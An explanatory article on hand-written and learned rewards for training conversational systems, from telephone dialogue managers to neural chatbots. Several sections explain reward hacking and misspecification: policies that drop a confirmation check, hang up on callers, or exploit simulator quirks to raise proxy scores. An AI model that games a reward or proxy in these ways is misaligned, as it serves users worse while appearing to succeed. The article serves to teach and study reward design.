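# Hand-written rewards and learned reward shaping in the training of conversational systems

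## How a conversational system learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving its actions numerical scores. Over many tries, the program shifts towards the actions that score higher. *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Kwan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) traces the method's use in conversational systems to 1997, when Levin and colleagues first treated the choice of a system's next move as a reinforcement learning problem. The early systems answered telephones and booked flights or found restaurants. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of the method on large language models, the programs behind today's chat assistants, to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

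*A survey of statistical user simulation techniques* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard reason for training a conversational system with rewards instead of having it copy good conversations. A record of past calls may show which calls succeeded, but nobody can label the best thing to say at each point in a call, because that depends on everything that comes after. A system that copies the record learns its most common strategy, which may not be the best one. Designers can usually define a successful call, however, and reinforcement learning needs only that definition, because the system learns what to say by trial and error.

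### One short call

For example, a caller might want a Chinese restaurant in the centre of town. The system asks what kind of food the caller would like, then which part of town. It names a restaurant. The caller asks for the phone number, the system reads it out, and the call ends.

The *state* is the information the system holds about the call at a given moment. Schatzmann and colleagues explain that it usually records whether the value of each slot (a piece of information the system has to collect, such as food or area) is unknown, known or confirmed. The *action* is what the system does next, and the *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. The *reward* is the number that follows each action. The scheme in the table comes from a tourist-information system described in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013). It gives 20 points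 for a successful dialogue and subtracts one for every turn.

| System turn | State before the turn | Action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | food unknown, area unknown | ask for the food | −1 |
| 2 | food known, area unknown | ask for the area | −1 |
| 3 | food known, area known | offer a restaurant | −1 |
| 4 | restaurant offered, number requested | give the number | −1 + 20 = 19 |

The *return* is the sum of the rewards, here 16. In general, the return from time t onwards is

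$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 the call is worth 16 at its start; with γ = 0.9 it is worth about 11.1, because the 20 points arrive late. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, the average over all the ways a call might go.

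A *Markov decision process* consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. It is called "Markov" because the next state and reward are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The state therefore has to include whatever still matters from earlier in the call. If it doesn't record that the caller has turned down a restaurant, no policy can learn to stop offering that restaurant.

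One of the simplest learning rules, Q-learning, shows how the numbers change behaviour. It keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every pair of state and action, an estimate of the return to come from taking action a in state s. After each turn, which brings reward r and leads to state s′, the program corrects the entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\big]$$

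Here α sets the size of the correction. After one successful call, only the entry for giving the number rises. In a later call, the entry for offering a restaurant rises too, because it leads to a state where giving the number already has a higher entry. After enough calls, the final success also raises the entry for the opening question. The system must sometimes act at random during these calls, or it would keep repeating the first actions that happened to succeed and never find better ones.

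### What the system cannot observe

The system has less information than the table above implies. Its evidence that the caller wants Chinese food is the output of a speech recogniser, and in 2013 Young and colleagues put word error rates at 15 to 30 per cent in places such as cars and public spaces. Even perfect speech recognition would leave some uncertainty, because what people say is only a clue to what they want. Young and colleagues therefore split the hidden state into the user's goal, the user's actual last utterance, and the history of the dialogue.

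A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is the same model with this ignorance built in. The system receives an observation o in place of the state, and keeps a *belief* b, a probability for every state that it might be in. After each action a and observation o it updates the belief:

$$b_{t+1}(s') = \eta \; P(o_{t+1} \mid s', a_t) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

The sum gives the probability of each state s′ before the system hears anything new. The factor in front is the probability of what the system then hears if s′ is the true state, and η scales the products so that they add up to one.

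Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Chinese or Japanese food, and the recogniser outputs "Chinese" 70 per cent of the time when the caller said Chinese and 20 per cent of the time when the caller said Japanese. One output of "Chinese" raises the system's belief that the caller wants Chinese food from 0.50 to 0.78, and a second raises it to 0.92. A single recognition error therefore has a limited effect, and the system eventually understands a caller who repeats a request.

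The policy now maps beliefs to actions, and the reward determines how sure the system must be to act without checking. If the reward subtracts one point for a checking question and 20 for a wrong restaurant, asking raises the expected reward whenever it cuts the chance of failure by more than five percentage points. The system therefore learns when to confirm from these two numbers rather than from a hand-written rule, and changing either number would change how much doubt justifies a question.

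### Practising on simulated users

Young and colleagues estimated that a realistic system of their day needed around 100,000 dialogues to learn this way. At two minutes a call, that is 139 days of continuous talking, much of it with a system that still chooses badly. Old recordings are not an adequate substitute. Schatzmann and colleagues observed that annotated collections held around a thousand dialogues, while even trivial tasks had over 100,000 combinations of state and action. A recording also cannot show how a caller would have answered a question the system never asked.

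Developers therefore train against a *simulated user*, a program that plays the human's part in the conversation. Kwan and colleagues describe two main ways to build one. An agenda-based simulator draws a random goal, keeps a stack of things still to say or ask, and works through it by fixed rules. A data-driven simulator learns from recorded conversations to produce a plausible next reply.

Training with a simulator is convenient, but Young and colleagues warned that policy training is extremely good at exploiting inconsistencies in the simulator's behaviour. A policy could score very well against the simulator it was trained on and then do poorly with real callers. Their partial remedy was to train on one simulator and test on another.

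Language models now simulate users far more fluently, but they still behave differently from real users. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the place of the simulated customers in τ-bench, a test in which a customer-service system handles airline and retail requests. The system succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with the people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulators. Real customers were terse and sometimes cross, whereas GPT-4o, playing a customer, almost never gave a short answer and was polite in 49 per cent of its turns, compared with 15 per cent for people. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison with participants in four countries and found that simulated users were the poorest stand-ins for speakers of African American Vernacular English and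 Indian English. Both studies examined testing rather than training, but a policy trained with patient, forthcoming simulated customers gets little practice with impatient or terse ones.

### The same picture for a language model

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Yang and colleagues fit this to the scheme by treating the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model as the policy, since it assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Moving to the next state involves no chance, because the new token is added to the end of the text. The reward usually arrives once, when the reply is complete, and γ is almost always 1. A smaller γ would shrink the final reward more for long replies than for short ones, and so favour brevity.

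*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) pairs the token view with a coarser one for systems that act over many turns, in which each action is a whole reply. The restaurant call then has four actions again, where the token view might give it sixty. The user's unpredictable answers come between these actions, and the problem is again partially observable.

No table could hold an entry for every possible text, so training adjusts the model's probabilities directly. The model produces replies, the reward function scores them, and an update makes the tokens of better-than-expected replies more likely. Training must also determine how much each token contributed to the score, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Some common methods give every token in a reply equal credit or blame, which Zhang calls crude but workable for short outputs. Over dozens of turns this becomes uninformative, because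 a wrong step at turn 3 and all the sound steps after it receive the same penalty.

### Where the reward comes from

Text generation supplies every part of a Markov decision process except the reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists the reward as missing and as something developers have to construct from data. Telephone systems also lacked a reward, and their designers mostly wrote one themselves.

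A *hand-written reward* is a rule whose terms and weights a designer sets, like the 20 points and the one-point penalty above. A *reward model* is trained to predict a score from data such as ratings, user reactions, or people's choices between two replies. Yang and colleagues list another source of reward, a language model prompted to act as judge. It combines the two approaches, since a designer writes its instructions and the rest of its scoring behavior comes from its training. *Reward shaping* means adding an extra reward to the main one to guide learning.

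Discussions of reward often run together three things that a developer can do to an existing one.

- **Replacing it.** The developer discards the old scores. The 20 points and the one-point charges go, and a reward model's guess at the caller's rating takes their place.
- **Adding to it.** The old reward stays and something joins it, say two points whenever a slot goes from unknown to known. This is shaping. The restaurant call now returns 20 where it used to return 16, and whether the best policy stays the same depends on how the developer chooses the extra points.
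- **Spreading it.** The total stays the same but arrives earlier: five points on learning the food, five on learning the area, ten at the end. The call still returns 16. If it fails after both slots are full, a later turn has to take the ten points back, or the totals no longer match.

*RUDDER* (2018), a paper on delayed rewards, makes the same distinction between the last two. Shaping keeps the original reward, so the system must still trace a late score back to the early steps that earned it, whereas after a complete redistribution the late score is no longer needed. Yang and colleagues use the term "shaping" more loosely, to include bonuses for length, format and style, but if the designer actually wants shorter replies, a length penalty is part of the main reward.

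### When the reward measures the wrong thing

A program can check whether the restaurant suits a simulated user, because it drew that user's goal, but it cannot check this for a live caller. Suppose the designer gives the 20 points whenever the restaurant matches the food and area on record. The match is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity rewarded in place of what the designer wants, which is for the caller to get a suitable restaurant. Because the record may contain recognition errors, what the reward function scores differs from what the designer wants, a mismatch called *reward misspecification*.

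Suppose a careful policy reads the request back before searching, takes five turns, and finds a suitable restaurant for 95 per cent of callers. A hasty policy skips the check, takes four turns, and finds a suitable restaurant for 80 per cent. Both always offer a restaurant that matches the record, so the proxy gives the careful policy 15 points and the hasty one 16. If the 20 points depended on suitability, the careful policy would average 14 and the hasty one 12. Training on the proxy removes the read-back, which raises the score but sends more callers to the wrong restaurant. This is *reward hacking*: behaviour that raises the proxy without improving, or while worsening, what was wanted. It requires no cunning from the system, because training removes a question that loses a point and never earns one.

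*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose partly at random, two reward functions avoid this only if they rank every policy alike or one of them rates all policies the same. The theorem shows that some change of policy would raise one reward and lower the other, but not that training will find it. People pick a proxy because it tracks the goal under ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true one under some base policy, and reward hacking as the case where optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. When a careful script handles the call, a match with the record is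 good evidence that the caller was well served, but it becomes weaker evidence once training has removed the check that made the match reliable.

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) distinguishes three mistakes in designing a reward: giving the right ingredients the wrong weights, substituting a different quantity for the intended one, and measuring over too narrow a range. In a telephone system, these might be too large a penalty for each turn, a reward for matching the record, and a satisfaction score that covers only callers who stay for the survey. Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic control, insulin dosing and a video game. In five cases, training on the faulty reward lowered the true reward, and larger models tended to score higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. None of the simulations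 involved conversation.

Conversation offers more direct evidence that a sensible-looking rule can miss what users care about. τ-bench gives a reward of 1 if the customer database ends in exactly the expected state and 0 otherwise. Human participants in a study by Zhou and colleagues judged that 70.6 per cent of the conversations with a reward of 0 had succeeded, and that 33 per cent of those with a reward of 1 had failed or only partly succeeded. The participants were playing a role, and later audits found faults in some of the benchmark's tasks, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Even so, a system trained on that rule would often receive no reward for conversations that its users thought had gone well.

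One response is to learn the reward from people instead of writing it by hand. Laidlaw and colleagues still class learned rewards as proxies, and Skalse and colleagues warn that optimising them can also be dangerous. A learned reward avoids the risk of setting the wrong penalty per turn by hand, but someone still has to choose whom to ask, what to ask them, and which conversations to show them. Throughout the history of these systems, a central question has been whether learning the reward removes the designer's errors or moves them into the data.

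## Writing the reward by hand for task-oriented systems

A task-oriented system has one defined job, such as finding a flight or a restaurant. To score its calls, the designer has to decide how many extra questions are worth asking to avoid one mistake, and how bad it is to send a caller away with nothing.

### Asking for a day and a month

Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert (2000), in *A Stochastic Model of Human-Machine Interaction for Learning Dialog Strategies*, worked through a system so small that the whole problem fits on a page. It has to get a day and a month from the caller and then close the dialogue. They scored it by a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed, so training tries to lower it:

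$$C = w_i N_i + w_e N_e + w_f N_f$$

Here N_i is the number of turns, N_e the number of values the system got wrong, and N_f the number still missing at the end. The designer chooses the three weights.

The system could close at once, which takes one turn and leaves both values missing. It could ask one open question ("What date?") and then close, with a probability p₂ of misrecognising each value. Or it could ask for the day, ask for the month and close, which takes three turns but has a lower error rate, p₁, because each question narrows the words the recogniser has to distinguish. The table gives the expected cost of each policy, with numerical results for w_i = 1, w_e = 5 and w_f = 3.

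| Policy | Expected cost | Good recogniser (p₂ = 0.3, p₁ = 0.1) | Poor recogniser (p₂ = 0.6, p₁ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close at once | w_i + 2w_f | 7 | 7 |
| One open question | 2w_i + 2p₂w_e | 5 | 8 |
| Two specific questions | 3w_i + 2p₁w_e | 4 | 8 |

The best policy is to ask two specific questions with the good recogniser and to hang up on every caller with the poor one. Hanging up is what the system should learn from this reward, because with the poor recogniser each specific question loses one point for the turn and an expected 2.5 points for errors, but avoids only a three-point penalty for a missing value.

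The best policy depends on the error rates. Asking two specific questions is better than asking one open question when 2w_e(p₂ − p₁) is greater than w_i. With these weights, that means the error rate for the open question, p₂, must exceed the rate for the specific questions, p₁, by more than ten percentage points. Closing at once is better than asking the specific questions when p₁ exceeds (w_f − w_i)/w_e, or 40 per cent, and better than asking the open question when p₂ exceeds 50 per cent.

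Whether the system should hang up depends on what happens to the caller next. If a human operator picks up the failed calls, giving up early may be sensible. If nobody does, the designer has set w_f too low. Values of 1, 3 and 4 all look reasonable, but they lead to different behaviour. Raising w_f from 3 to 4 increases the penalty for closing at once to 9, and the system with the poor recogniser starts asking questions again. Lowering it to 1 reduces the penalty to 3, and then even the system with the good recogniser hangs up.

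Levin and colleagues then trained a flight-information system against a simulated user. Its cost function had four terms: the length of the dialogue, the amount of data fetched from the database, the amount presented to the caller, and a penalty for failing the task. The first policy closed the dialogue at once, which gives the lowest cost until the system has found a way to finish a task. After 23 epochs, or rounds of training, the policy asked for the details it needed, searched the database, widened or narrowed the request when the search returned nothing or too much, presented the flights and closed the dialogue. Several research groups had designed much the same strategy by hand, whereas Levin and colleagues had written only the cost function. They admitted, though, that they had no method for choosing its weights.

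### Twenty points for success, minus one per turn

Later work mostly settled on a simpler formula, the one from the restaurant call: 20 points for success, minus one for each turn. Casanueva, Budzianowski and colleagues (2017), in *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management*, built it into a set of 18 simulated tasks so that researchers could compare learning methods on equal terms. If a policy succeeds with probability p and takes T turns on average, its expected return (ignoring any discount) is

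$$20p - T$$

An extra question again raises the expected reward only if it adds more than five percentage points to the chance of success. If the system is already 96 per cent likely to have the right restaurant, another question can add at most four points, so a well-trained system will not ask it, even if callers would happily spend five seconds to be sure.

The formula can also favour hanging up over continuing a dialogue. A dialogue of eight turns with a 30 per cent chance of success has an expected return of 6 − 8 = −2, while ending the call after one turn scores −1. In general, a dialogue of T turns has a higher expected return than hanging up after one turn only if its chance of success is above (T − 1)/20, which is 35 per cent for eight turns. At 22 turns this threshold exceeds 100 per cent. Casanueva and colleagues allowed dialogues of up to 25 turns, so a system that found the right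 restaurant on turn 22 would score −2, one point less than a system that hung up after one turn.

These cases are realistic. A system that hung up on every user would have averaged −1. A2C, one of the learning methods in the benchmark, averaged less than that on half of the 18 tasks after 4,000 training dialogues. Its worst result was −6.0, on a laptop-shopping task where it succeeded in 27.3 per cent of dialogues.

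The formula can give a higher score to a policy that fails more often. In one task, simulated users looking for restaurants in Cambridge volunteered little information, and the system misunderstood 15 per cent of what they said. A hand-written policy succeeded in 95.9 per cent of dialogues and averaged 9.7 points. DQN, a version of Q-learning that replaces the table with a neural network, succeeded in 90.7 per cent but averaged 10.3 points. The scores imply that DQN's dialogues were about 1.6 turns shorter, which under this reward outweighs about five more failures per hundred dialogues. If a success were worth more than about 32 points, the hand-written policy would score higher, although a policy trained with that larger bonus would probably behave differently too. Across all the tasks, the hand-written policy had a higher average score than the best learning method and a higher success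 rate, at 92.1 per cent against 80.7 per cent. Casanueva and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of learning in large state spaces.

Some designers also subtract points for failure. If success earns 20 and failure loses 20, the expected return becomes 40p − 20 − T. The −20 is the same for every policy, so the penalty has the same effect as doubling the success bonus to 40. A question is now worth asking if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points, and the eight-turn dialogue with a 30 per cent chance of success has an expected return of −16, compared with −21 for hanging up.

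Neither version distinguishes sending a caller to the wrong restaurant from sending them nowhere, because both count as failures. The date example did, with separate weights for wrong and missing values. The simpler formula leaves the designer fewer numbers to guess, but a designer who thinks misleading people is worse than giving up can't build that into the reward.

### Paek's objections

Paek concluded in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2006) that reinforcement learning was probably not ready for commercial telephone systems. Much of the argument concerned the reward, which Paek called perhaps the most hand-crafted part of the method. Designers almost always set it by intuition, yet the system's overall behaviour is very sensitive to it.

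This is a practical problem for a company with customers. If a client complains that the system did something odd six turns into a call, the developer of an ordinary dialogue program can find the rule responsible and edit it. No single rule is responsible in a trained system, so the developer may have to change the reward, the state or the discount, retrain, and hope that the rest of the conversation stays the same. Paek thought many developers would be better off writing rules they understood.

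Paek also objected to giving every user the same reward. A penalty for each turn suits a caller who wants to buy a ticket and leave, but not someone comparing holiday prices, who may welcome a longer conversation. The reward could depend on the type of user, or the designer could train several policies and switch between them. Both options require the system to identify the type of user, and the first also enlarges the state space.

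The remaining complaints were about evidence. Researchers commonly trained and tested a policy on the same simulated user, which Paek called "essentially cheating". They also tended to compare learned policies with hand-written ones by total reward, although nobody had tuned the hand-written policies to raise that reward. This objection applies to the Cambridge restaurant figures above, where DQN had trained for thousands of dialogues to save turns and outscored a hand-written policy that had not been tuned to save them.

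Designers reasonably replied, and Paek agreed, that a written reward makes explicit what the system is supposed to achieve. Other people can therefore inspect it and use it in controlled experiments, for instance to measure what a new feature adds. A dialogue program made of several hundred hand-written rules also trades errors against dialogue length, but its code doesn't show how much weight each gets. In the date example, anyone who sees the cost function can work out by hand that the system will hang up once the recogniser gets bad enough.

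That reply is strongest for small systems. With dozens of slots and uncertain speech recognition, nobody can do the sum by hand, and the designer has to train a policy and watch it to learn what the weights imply. Paek expected most developers to accept the default numbers without understanding them and later be puzzled by what the system did.

### A system trained only on task completion

Paek asked how well such simple rewards reflect real users' reactions. Singh, Litman and colleagues (2000) had already provided some evidence in *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*. Their system, NJFun, learned from people instead of a simulator. It was a telephone service that suggested things to do in New Jersey, given an activity, a place and a time of day.

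NJFun's reward was +1 if the system searched its database for exactly the three values in the caller's assigned task and −1 if it did not, with no penalty for extra turns. It didn't need one because the designers had already restricted the system's choices. NJFun could ask for each item at most twice, so calls could not drag on. Unlike the flight system of Levin and colleagues, it could not say goodbye in the opening state. Learning decided only how open each question should be and whether to confirm an answer, in 42 states with two options each. That still left 2⁴² possible policies, but every one of them produced a conversation that made sense. The designers had thus built some of their preferences into the list of permitted actions, so those preferences needed no weight in the reward. However, a badly chosen restriction can rule out the best policy.

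For training, 54 AT&T employees made 311 complete calls to a version of the system that chose at random between its two options. Singh and colleagues used these calls to estimate how callers responded, computed the best policy, and tested it in 124 calls from 21 other employees. The learned policy opened with "How may I help you?", asked narrower questions if that failed, and confirmed mainly when the recogniser had low confidence. The share of calls with an exactly correct search rose from 52 to 64 per cent.

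Singh and colleagues also scored the calls on measures that had played no part in training.

| Measure | Range | Training calls | Test calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact completion (the reward) | −1 to 1 | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Completion with partial credit | −1 to 3 | 1.72 | 2.18 |
| Accuracy of the values searched for | 0 to 3 | 2.48 | 2.67 |
| Caller's verdict: good, so-so or bad | −1 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
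| "It was easy to find the place" | 1 to 5 | 3.38 | 3.39 |
| "NJFun understood what I said" | 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 3.52 |
| "I'd use NJFun regularly" | 1 to 5 | 2.87 | 2.72 |

The two measures most like the reward showed statistically significant improvements, while the change in the reward itself just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.059). None of the callers' own ratings changed significantly. With 21 callers, the test could easily have missed a modest change in satisfaction, but task completion rose by 12 percentage points without any obvious increase in how much people liked the service.

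Part of the reason may be that the reward set a stricter standard than callers did. If a caller wanted wine tasting near Lambertville in the morning and the system searched for any morning activity in the state, the reward was −1, the same as for a search in the wrong town, even though the list the caller heard included the right winery. The partial-credit measure gave that call 1 out of 3.

The average also combined different results for new and practised callers. Each person was supposed to carry out six tasks. On the last four, when people had some practice, completion rose from 46 per cent under the random policy to 69 per cent under the learned one. On the first two it fell from 66 to 55 per cent, though that drop was not significant. The reward counted every call equally, and most of the training calls came from people who already knew the system. Developers of a service that most people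 call only once would want different training calls, even with the same reward.

### How people choose the numbers

Paek's claim that designers rely on intuition was based on knowledge of the field. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, design a reward.

The task was a small computer game in which a creature moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random, about once in ten steps. The aim is to spend as many of the 200 steps as possible without hunger. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One easy correct answer was to give one point for every step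 without hunger and zero otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from that reward.

Nearly everyone (97 per cent) wrote something more elaborate, and 53 per cent ended with a reward whose best policy was not the one they wanted. The most common cause was ranking the four conditions from best to worst and assigning points to match, which 83 per cent of the participants did. One of them gave 1 point for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry and −1 for being both. Because rewards add up over time, the best policy under these numbers is to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 on most steps, instead of risking thirst on the walk to the food. A designer would make the same mistake by giving a telephone system a point on every turn when it already knew the caller's choice of food, because the system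 could earn more by prolonging the call.

Many of these faults appeared only in some layouts, so a participant who happened to test on an easy layout would not have seen them. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the final rewards worked, compared with 47 per cent when food and water were in opposite corners.

Booth and colleagues also found that a reward can be good for one learning set-up and bad for another. They ranked 5,196 reward functions for the game by how well a Q-learning program did with each. When they changed the discount from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order). Among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did far better than their final choice under at least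 one standard algorithm. These findings add to Paek's warning that behaviour is sensitive to the reward, because they show that how well a reward works can depend on settings unrelated to what the designer wants.

This experiment covered an hour's work on one toy game, so the percentages may not apply to a team that spends months on a telephone service. But the game was also easier than a telephone service, because it had only four numbers to set and a known right answer. Designing rewards by trial and error is common. In a separate survey by Booth and colleagues, 92 per cent of 24 practitioners had designed their latest reward this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) found the same in all eight driving projects whose researchers described their process. It also found that only one of ten driving papers had published its reward, discount, stopping conditions and time step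 in full. That weakens the designers' reply to Paek, because outsiders can inspect an explicit objective only if its owners publish it.

### Checking a written reward

A reward function can be tested by training a policy and looking at what it does, but this is slow and shows the faults of only one policy in one setting. Some checks need no training. The journal version of the driving study, by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023), sets out eight sanity checks for finding flaws in a reward function, similar to comparing a long successful call with an immediate goodbye.

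Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this kind of comparison into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Someone who knows the task says which of two recorded episodes is better, for many pairs. The reward function ranks the same pairs by their returns. The coefficient measures the agreement:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

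P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward function agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as equal, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ranks as equal. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

The usual formula gives 15 points to a call that succeeds in 5 turns, 8 to a success in 12 turns, −1 to a hang-up after one turn and −3 to a success in 23 turns. A service manager would probably rank the four calls in the same order, but with the last two swapped. The two rankings then agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the coefficient unchanged. So does potential-based shaping, given a shared distribution of starting states and the infinite-horizon setting of the proof. The coefficient should stay the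 same in both cases, because neither change alters what the designer is asking for.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, tested whether the coefficient helps people choose better reward weights. They asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights for a simulated moon landing. Everyone could see 15 pairs of recorded landings, the return their weights gave to each landing, and which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Six of them also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Programs trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for the other five. The size of the benefit is very uncertain because the groups were tiny and the standard errors were close to 20 percentage points. The work remained tedious even with the coefficient. Participants who saw it changed their weights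 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those who did not.

A high score also covers only the episodes that someone thought to compare, and a trained policy may behave in ways that none of them shows. The manager's four calls would never reveal a reward that favours keeping a caller on the line. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for test situations likely to expose a fault in the reward. In its driving simulations, the useful situations often looked easy. The automated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other cars, a situation that a rule for picking the hardest-looking roads would have missed. The designer in these experiments was also simulated. For a telephone service, the result is a reason to test quiet, simple calls as well as noisy ones.

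### Repairing it

Once a fault is known, the designer can edit the weights and train again, but this is more trial and error. An older proposal, *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The designer chose it with particular training situations in mind, so it is good evidence there and weaker evidence elsewhere. The learning program infers which true objectives would explain the designer's choice, and in new situations it avoids actions that would be bad under some of them. A system whose reward was written for restaurant bookings would then be cautious when a caller reported an allergy. The high rate of faulty rewards in the study by Booth and colleagues supports treating written rewards this way. However, the approach assumes that the written reward works well in the situations it was written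 for, and about one participant in six in that study failed even on the easy layouts.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, dropped that assumption. Their method keeps the written reward and learns a correction g to add to it:

$$\hat{r}(s, a, s') = r_{\text{written}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

The program trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, such as an existing script. A person judges which of the two did better in each of a number of episodes, and the program adjusts g to fit those judgements. Two rules keep the adjustment small. First, g stays near zero for pairs that the written reward already ranked correctly. Second, when the ranking was wrong, the program is biased toward lowering the reward for the worse behaviour rather than raising it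 for the better one, because most known cases of reward hacking come from a reward that is too high somewhere. The program then trains the policy again on the adjusted reward.

For example, the hasty restaurant policy skipped the read-back and scored 16, while the careful one scored 15. A reviewer who knows what each caller wanted listens to calls from both policies and tends to favour the careful one. The repair might then subtract four points from any offer made without a read-back, which would lower the hasty policy to 12 and leave the careful one at 15. The rest of the reward stays as the designer wrote it. Unlike shaping, the correction is meant to change which policy is best.

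Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems whose rewards were known to be faulty: traffic control, pandemic lockdown rules, insulin dosing and a small grid game. It matched or beat every alternative they tried, including learning a reward from scratch, and usually needed fewer comparisons. A program supplied the comparisons using the true reward, so the experiments give little evidence about how the method would work with tired or inconsistent human reviewers. In the insulin problem, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the results worse again.

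A designer can now also describe the goal in plain language and have a language model write the reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this with Gemini 3 on the traffic, pandemic and insulin problems, using the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how well each reward agreed with the true one. When the goal was simply to maximise average traffic speed, a reward written from a detailed description scored a perfect 1.00. For an insulin goal that put the patient's health first, the score was only 0.21, even though the description was equally detailed and another model had prepared it from the true reward's code.

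They then split the job. Language models first proposed the quantities the reward should count. A language model given the same description then chose between pairs of imagined outcomes, and the program worked out the weights from its choices. The insulin score rose to 0.84. The model evidently had enough information to choose the better outcome even when it could not write suitable numbers directly. The split did not always help. On a traffic goal that balanced speed against safe distances, neither approach scored above 0.27. None of the tests involved conversation or human judges.

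## Hand-written rewards for systems that compose their own sentences

The telephone systems chose from a short list of moves, such as asking for the area or offering a restaurant, and their designers wrote the sentences. A bad reward could therefore make such a system hasty but not ungrammatical. In the mid-2010s researchers began to apply reinforcement learning to neural networks that build each reply word by word, which greatly increased the number of possible outputs. One system described below had a vocabulary of about 4,900 words and allowed up to 12 words per question, giving about 10⁴⁴ possible strings, nearly all of them nonsense.

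A network learning from scratch by trial and error would almost never produce a sentence, so developers first train it to imitate human text and then continue with reinforcement learning. The network learns grammar through imitation, but once imitation training stops, only the reward preserves grammar, meaning and variety. If two wordings earn the same reward, nothing in the training favors the one a person would use. The same parameters determine what the network asks for and how it phrases the request, so an update that improves what it asks for can damage its phrasing.

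### Three terms for a good chat

Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, trained a chatbot that had no task, which meant there was no success to score. They wrote a reward with three terms instead, for ease of answering, new information and coherence:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s \in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p(s \mid a) \qquad r_2 = -\log \cos(h_i, h_{i+1})$$

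$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p(a \mid q, p') + \frac{1}{N_q}\log p_{\text{back}}(q \mid a)$$

$$r = 0.25\,r_1 + 0.25\,r_2 + 0.5\,r_3$$

Here a is the bot's reply. S is a list of eight dull responses, such as "I have no idea", and r₁ is high when a network trained by imitation assigns them low probability as answers to a. In r₂, the vectors h are the network's numerical summaries of two consecutive turns by the same speaker, so r₂ is low when a speaker repeats itself. The coherence term r₃ is high when the reply is probable given the two previous turns, p′ and q, and when a second network assigns high probability to q given the reply. Each N is a count of items or words, and dividing by it stops long sentences from dominating.

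Li and colleagues set the weights of the three reward terms by hand, but trained networks compute the terms themselves. The coherence term also discourages garbled replies, because the imitation network assigns them low probability.

Two copies of the bot practised by talking to each other for up to five turns, starting from an earlier version trained only for coherence. The earlier version's conversations lasted 3.40 turns on average before one copy gave a dull or repetitive reply, and training with the full reward raised this to 4.48. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the measure ended a conversation at much the same phrases that the reward penalised. Better evidence comes from human judges, who preferred the new bot's five-turn conversations in 72 per cent of comparisons and the old bot's in 12 per cent, though for single replies the figures were only 40 and 36 per cent. However,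 the judges only read conversations between two bots and did not talk to one themselves.

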